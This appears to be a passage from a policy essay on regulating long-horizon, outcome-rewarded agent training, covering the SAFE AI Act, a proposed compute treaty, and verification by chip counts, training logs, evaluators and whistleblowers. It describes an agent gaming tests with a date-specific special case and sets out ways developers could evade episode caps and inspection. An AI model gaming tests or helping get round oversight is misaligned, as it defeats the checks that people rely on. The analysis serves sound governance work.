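Sponsors from both parties released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties for violations.

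| Rule | Does it reach training methods? | Could it impose an episode cap? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, developers must document them | Possibly, as a remedy for one model's risk |
| EU code of practice | Indirectly, through the risks of continuing development | No, unless the company chooses one |
| FRONTIER | Indirectly, through risk reports and audits | Probably not |
| MONITOR | Indirectly, when the developer seeks approval for release | Only by making approval depend on it |
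| SAFE AI | Arguably, through limits on "inputs" | Possibly |

SAFE AI comes closest to letting a regulator limit training methods. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause that would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power and data are plainly inputs. A set of 300-action tasks might be one too, but a reward rule is more naturally a method. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have to interpret such wording themselves and cannot simply defer to an agency's reading. If Congress wants the center to be able to limit reward rules, it should add "or training methods" to the clause.

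The centre could also require "meaningful human oversight", which might justify process rewards from human reviewers. Hashim and colleagues read this part as a power to ban fully automated AI research. It would be a weaker basis for capping episodes in other kinds of work.

The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models, but most of the bill's other measures would not start until 18 months later. The present Congress also ends in early January, when Democrats take control, so the bill's sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

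Some of the evaluations these laws would need don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a blueprint for federal regulation because the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that researchers haven't yet developed. A rule against a particular training method would partly avoid this problem, because inspectors could enforce it without measuring how dangerous the finished model was. *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that testing before release is not enough and that governments should define which systems are too risky to develop.

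Campaigners also disagree with the companies about who should set the rules. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards, with mandatory independent evaluations of AI development as well as finished models. That would give evaluators a reason to examine training, although the letter doesn't propose limiting any training method.

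### An international agreement

National laws leave foreign developers free to use the method, as supporters of faster American development point out. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty led by the United States and China. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The four researchers estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

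Their treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

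Better algorithms would make models trained under these limits steadily more capable, so the treaty would also restrict research. Governments would prohibit work that advanced AI towards superintelligence or made the treaty harder to verify. This ban could well cover methods for training agents over longer horizons. It could cover outcome rewards in a way that a limit on computing power cannot, but governments would have to monitor what researchers study and publish. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, create some risk of authoritarian abuse and give up the American lead, and they say the political will for it doesn't exist.

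Current diplomacy is far less ambitious. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate", but not common risk limits. Later that month, according to Al Jazeera, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, with independent oversight.

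### What chips can show

A treaty and a conditional promise between companies both depend on verification, which means outsiders checking that a developer is keeping to a limit. Inspectors can count the thousands of expensive, specialised chips that frontier training needs, but the reward rule and episode length are set in software, and an engineer can change them by editing a few lines of code.

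A model that uses 100 billion parameters to process each token needs about 200 billion operations to generate a token and about 600 billion more to train on it. A run of 10^22 operations can therefore cover 12.5 billion tokens, which could be divided into 12,500 episodes of a million tokens or 1.25 million episodes of 10,000 tokens. Long episodes need more memory and some extra arithmetic, but so do customers' long jobs.

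Scher and colleagues would first determine whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Reinforcement learning does both. In this example, a quarter of the arithmetic generates episodes, which looks much like serving customers. A developer could also generate episodes on the chips that run its public service, save the episodes, and train on them weeks later on other chips.

Chip counts are still useful for checking that a company has declared all of its training, but even a small gap in the accounts matters. If a company with 100,000 chips cannot account for 3% of them for a month, and each chip performs 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the missing chips could do about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. That is more than twice the treaty's upper limit and enough for almost three million of the long episodes above.

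### Logs, evaluators and whistleblowers

To check an episode cap, inspectors would need training records that include the reward code, the actions in each episode, the credit given to each action, and copies of the model saved during training. They could pick a saved copy at random, repeat the next training step from the recorded episodes, and check whether the result roughly matched the next copy. If 1% of the steps broke the rule, checking 300 random steps would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

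The calculation assumes that the logs are complete and that the inspector can recognise a violation. Inspectors would also need chip counts, because a secret run would not appear in the official logs. The logs contain a developer's most valuable methods, so inspectors could work inside the company and report only whether it had complied, but rivals and foreign governments would then have to trust the inspectors.

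Embedded evaluators could ask engineers what they had changed and why, and might learn, for example, that a string of short tasks was really one long task. METR's access at Anthropic shows that a company can admit outsiders and still control what they publish. Government evaluators under SAFE AI might be harder to refuse. They would still need automated checks, because Anthropic itself failed for a time to notice that its scoring programs could read the model's reasoning.

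Whistleblowers are most useful when many people know about a violation. If 50 employees know and each has a 5% chance of reporting it independently, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. With five employees, the chance falls to 23%, and a team of five could easily change a reward rule. Staff would also have little reason to report a method that the company's lawyers had told them was legal.

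| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip monitoring | Large undeclared runs | Cannot identify the reward rule |
| Log inspection | Episode length and how credit flows | Misses runs that the logs leave out |
| Embedded evaluators | Purpose and context | Depend on access and independence |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Small teams and disguised violations |

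Of the four methods, only log inspection directly examines what an episode cap limits. The others mainly help inspectors decide whether to believe the logs.

### Complying in form only

A developer could split the 300-action billing repair into three episodes of 100 actions, each starting from the files and notes that the previous one left. This shortens the horizon if a reviewer scores each episode without seeing what happens later, but the horizon is still 300 actions if all three episodes earn their reward when the tests pass at the end.

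It could disguise this with a second model that predicts whether the repair will succeed. Suppose the predicted chance is 0.3 at the start, 0.5 after 100 actions and 0.6 after 200, and the repair then succeeds, which counts as 1. The reward for each part of the repair is the rise over that part, so the rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. They add up to 0.7, the final result minus the first prediction. If the predictor was trained on how earlier repairs ended, those endings still affect what the agent does at action 40.

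MONA's overseer also estimates how well an action will turn out, but its approval must not depend on the action's actual results. A law that preserved this difference would have to limit how far back a result can affect the credit given to earlier actions by any route, including through a predictor. It would also have to draw a somewhat arbitrary line between results that may inform approval and results that may not, because every human reviewer has learned from how past projects turned out. Congress could exclude only results produced by the agent or by earlier versions of it.

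Companies could also change what counts as an action. One script might run 50 commands and count as a single action, or one agent might hand work to 100 helpers that each take 100 actions. Osogami's joint count would include all 10,000 of the helpers' actions. A second limit, on tokens, would make it harder to hide work inside scripts.

A ban on outcome-only rewards would be even easier to evade. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 and each approved action earns 0.001. The agent that adds a special case for one date loses 0.001 if the reviewer notices, so the trick still increases its expected reward if it raises the chance of passing by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the trick raises that chance from 40% to 90%, the penalty would have to exceed 0.5 to deter it. The law could require larger step rewards, but a developer could then give every action 10 points, whether good or bad, and those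 points cancel out when training compares attempts of equal length.

A developer can evade a limit on outcome rewards without using an explicit reward. It can let an agent attempt a job many times, keep the successful attempts and train the model to imitate them. This works as an outcome reward because every action in a successful attempt gets credit and failed attempts get none. To cover this method, the law would have to treat the choice of examples as a training signal.

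Copying a model trained elsewhere is harder to prevent. An American developer could start from a Chinese open-weight agent, or train its own model on a foreign agent's outputs, without running a long episode itself. Cohen's exemption would therefore have to cover only the imitation of people. Inspectors could ask for records of where training data came from, but agents now write so much public code that even an honest developer's model would learn some of their habits. A law could more realistically forbid deliberate copying than keep every trace of agents' outputs out of the data.

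### Compared with a cap on computing power

A simple cap on computing power would avoid most of these problems of definition, because an operation counts the same regardless of episode length or reward. Inspectors could enforce the cap largely by monitoring chips, without reading a company's most sensitive code. Copying would remain a problem, since a small training run can reproduce abilities first developed in a much larger one.

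The cap would be a poor way to limit outcome-rewarded training. At $2 per chip-hour and typical efficiency, the $294,000 that DeepSeek spent on teaching R1 to reason would buy roughly 1.6 × 10^23 operations, or about 4% of the model's total. A cap that allowed the base model would probably have left room for the reinforcement learning, and a stricter one would also have stopped the pre-training on text, which worries critics of outcome rewards much less. Training agents takes more computing power than training R1 on short problems did, so a cap would restrict it somewhat more.

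A separate cap on reinforcement learning would be better targeted, but inspectors would again have to tell training episodes from ordinary use. Computing power is more useful for deciding which companies to inspect, which is roughly how the EU uses it. Companies above a threshold could be required to open their training logs to inspectors, who would check whether they had complied with the episode cap. Small developers would avoid the expense, and regulators could lower the threshold as algorithms improved.
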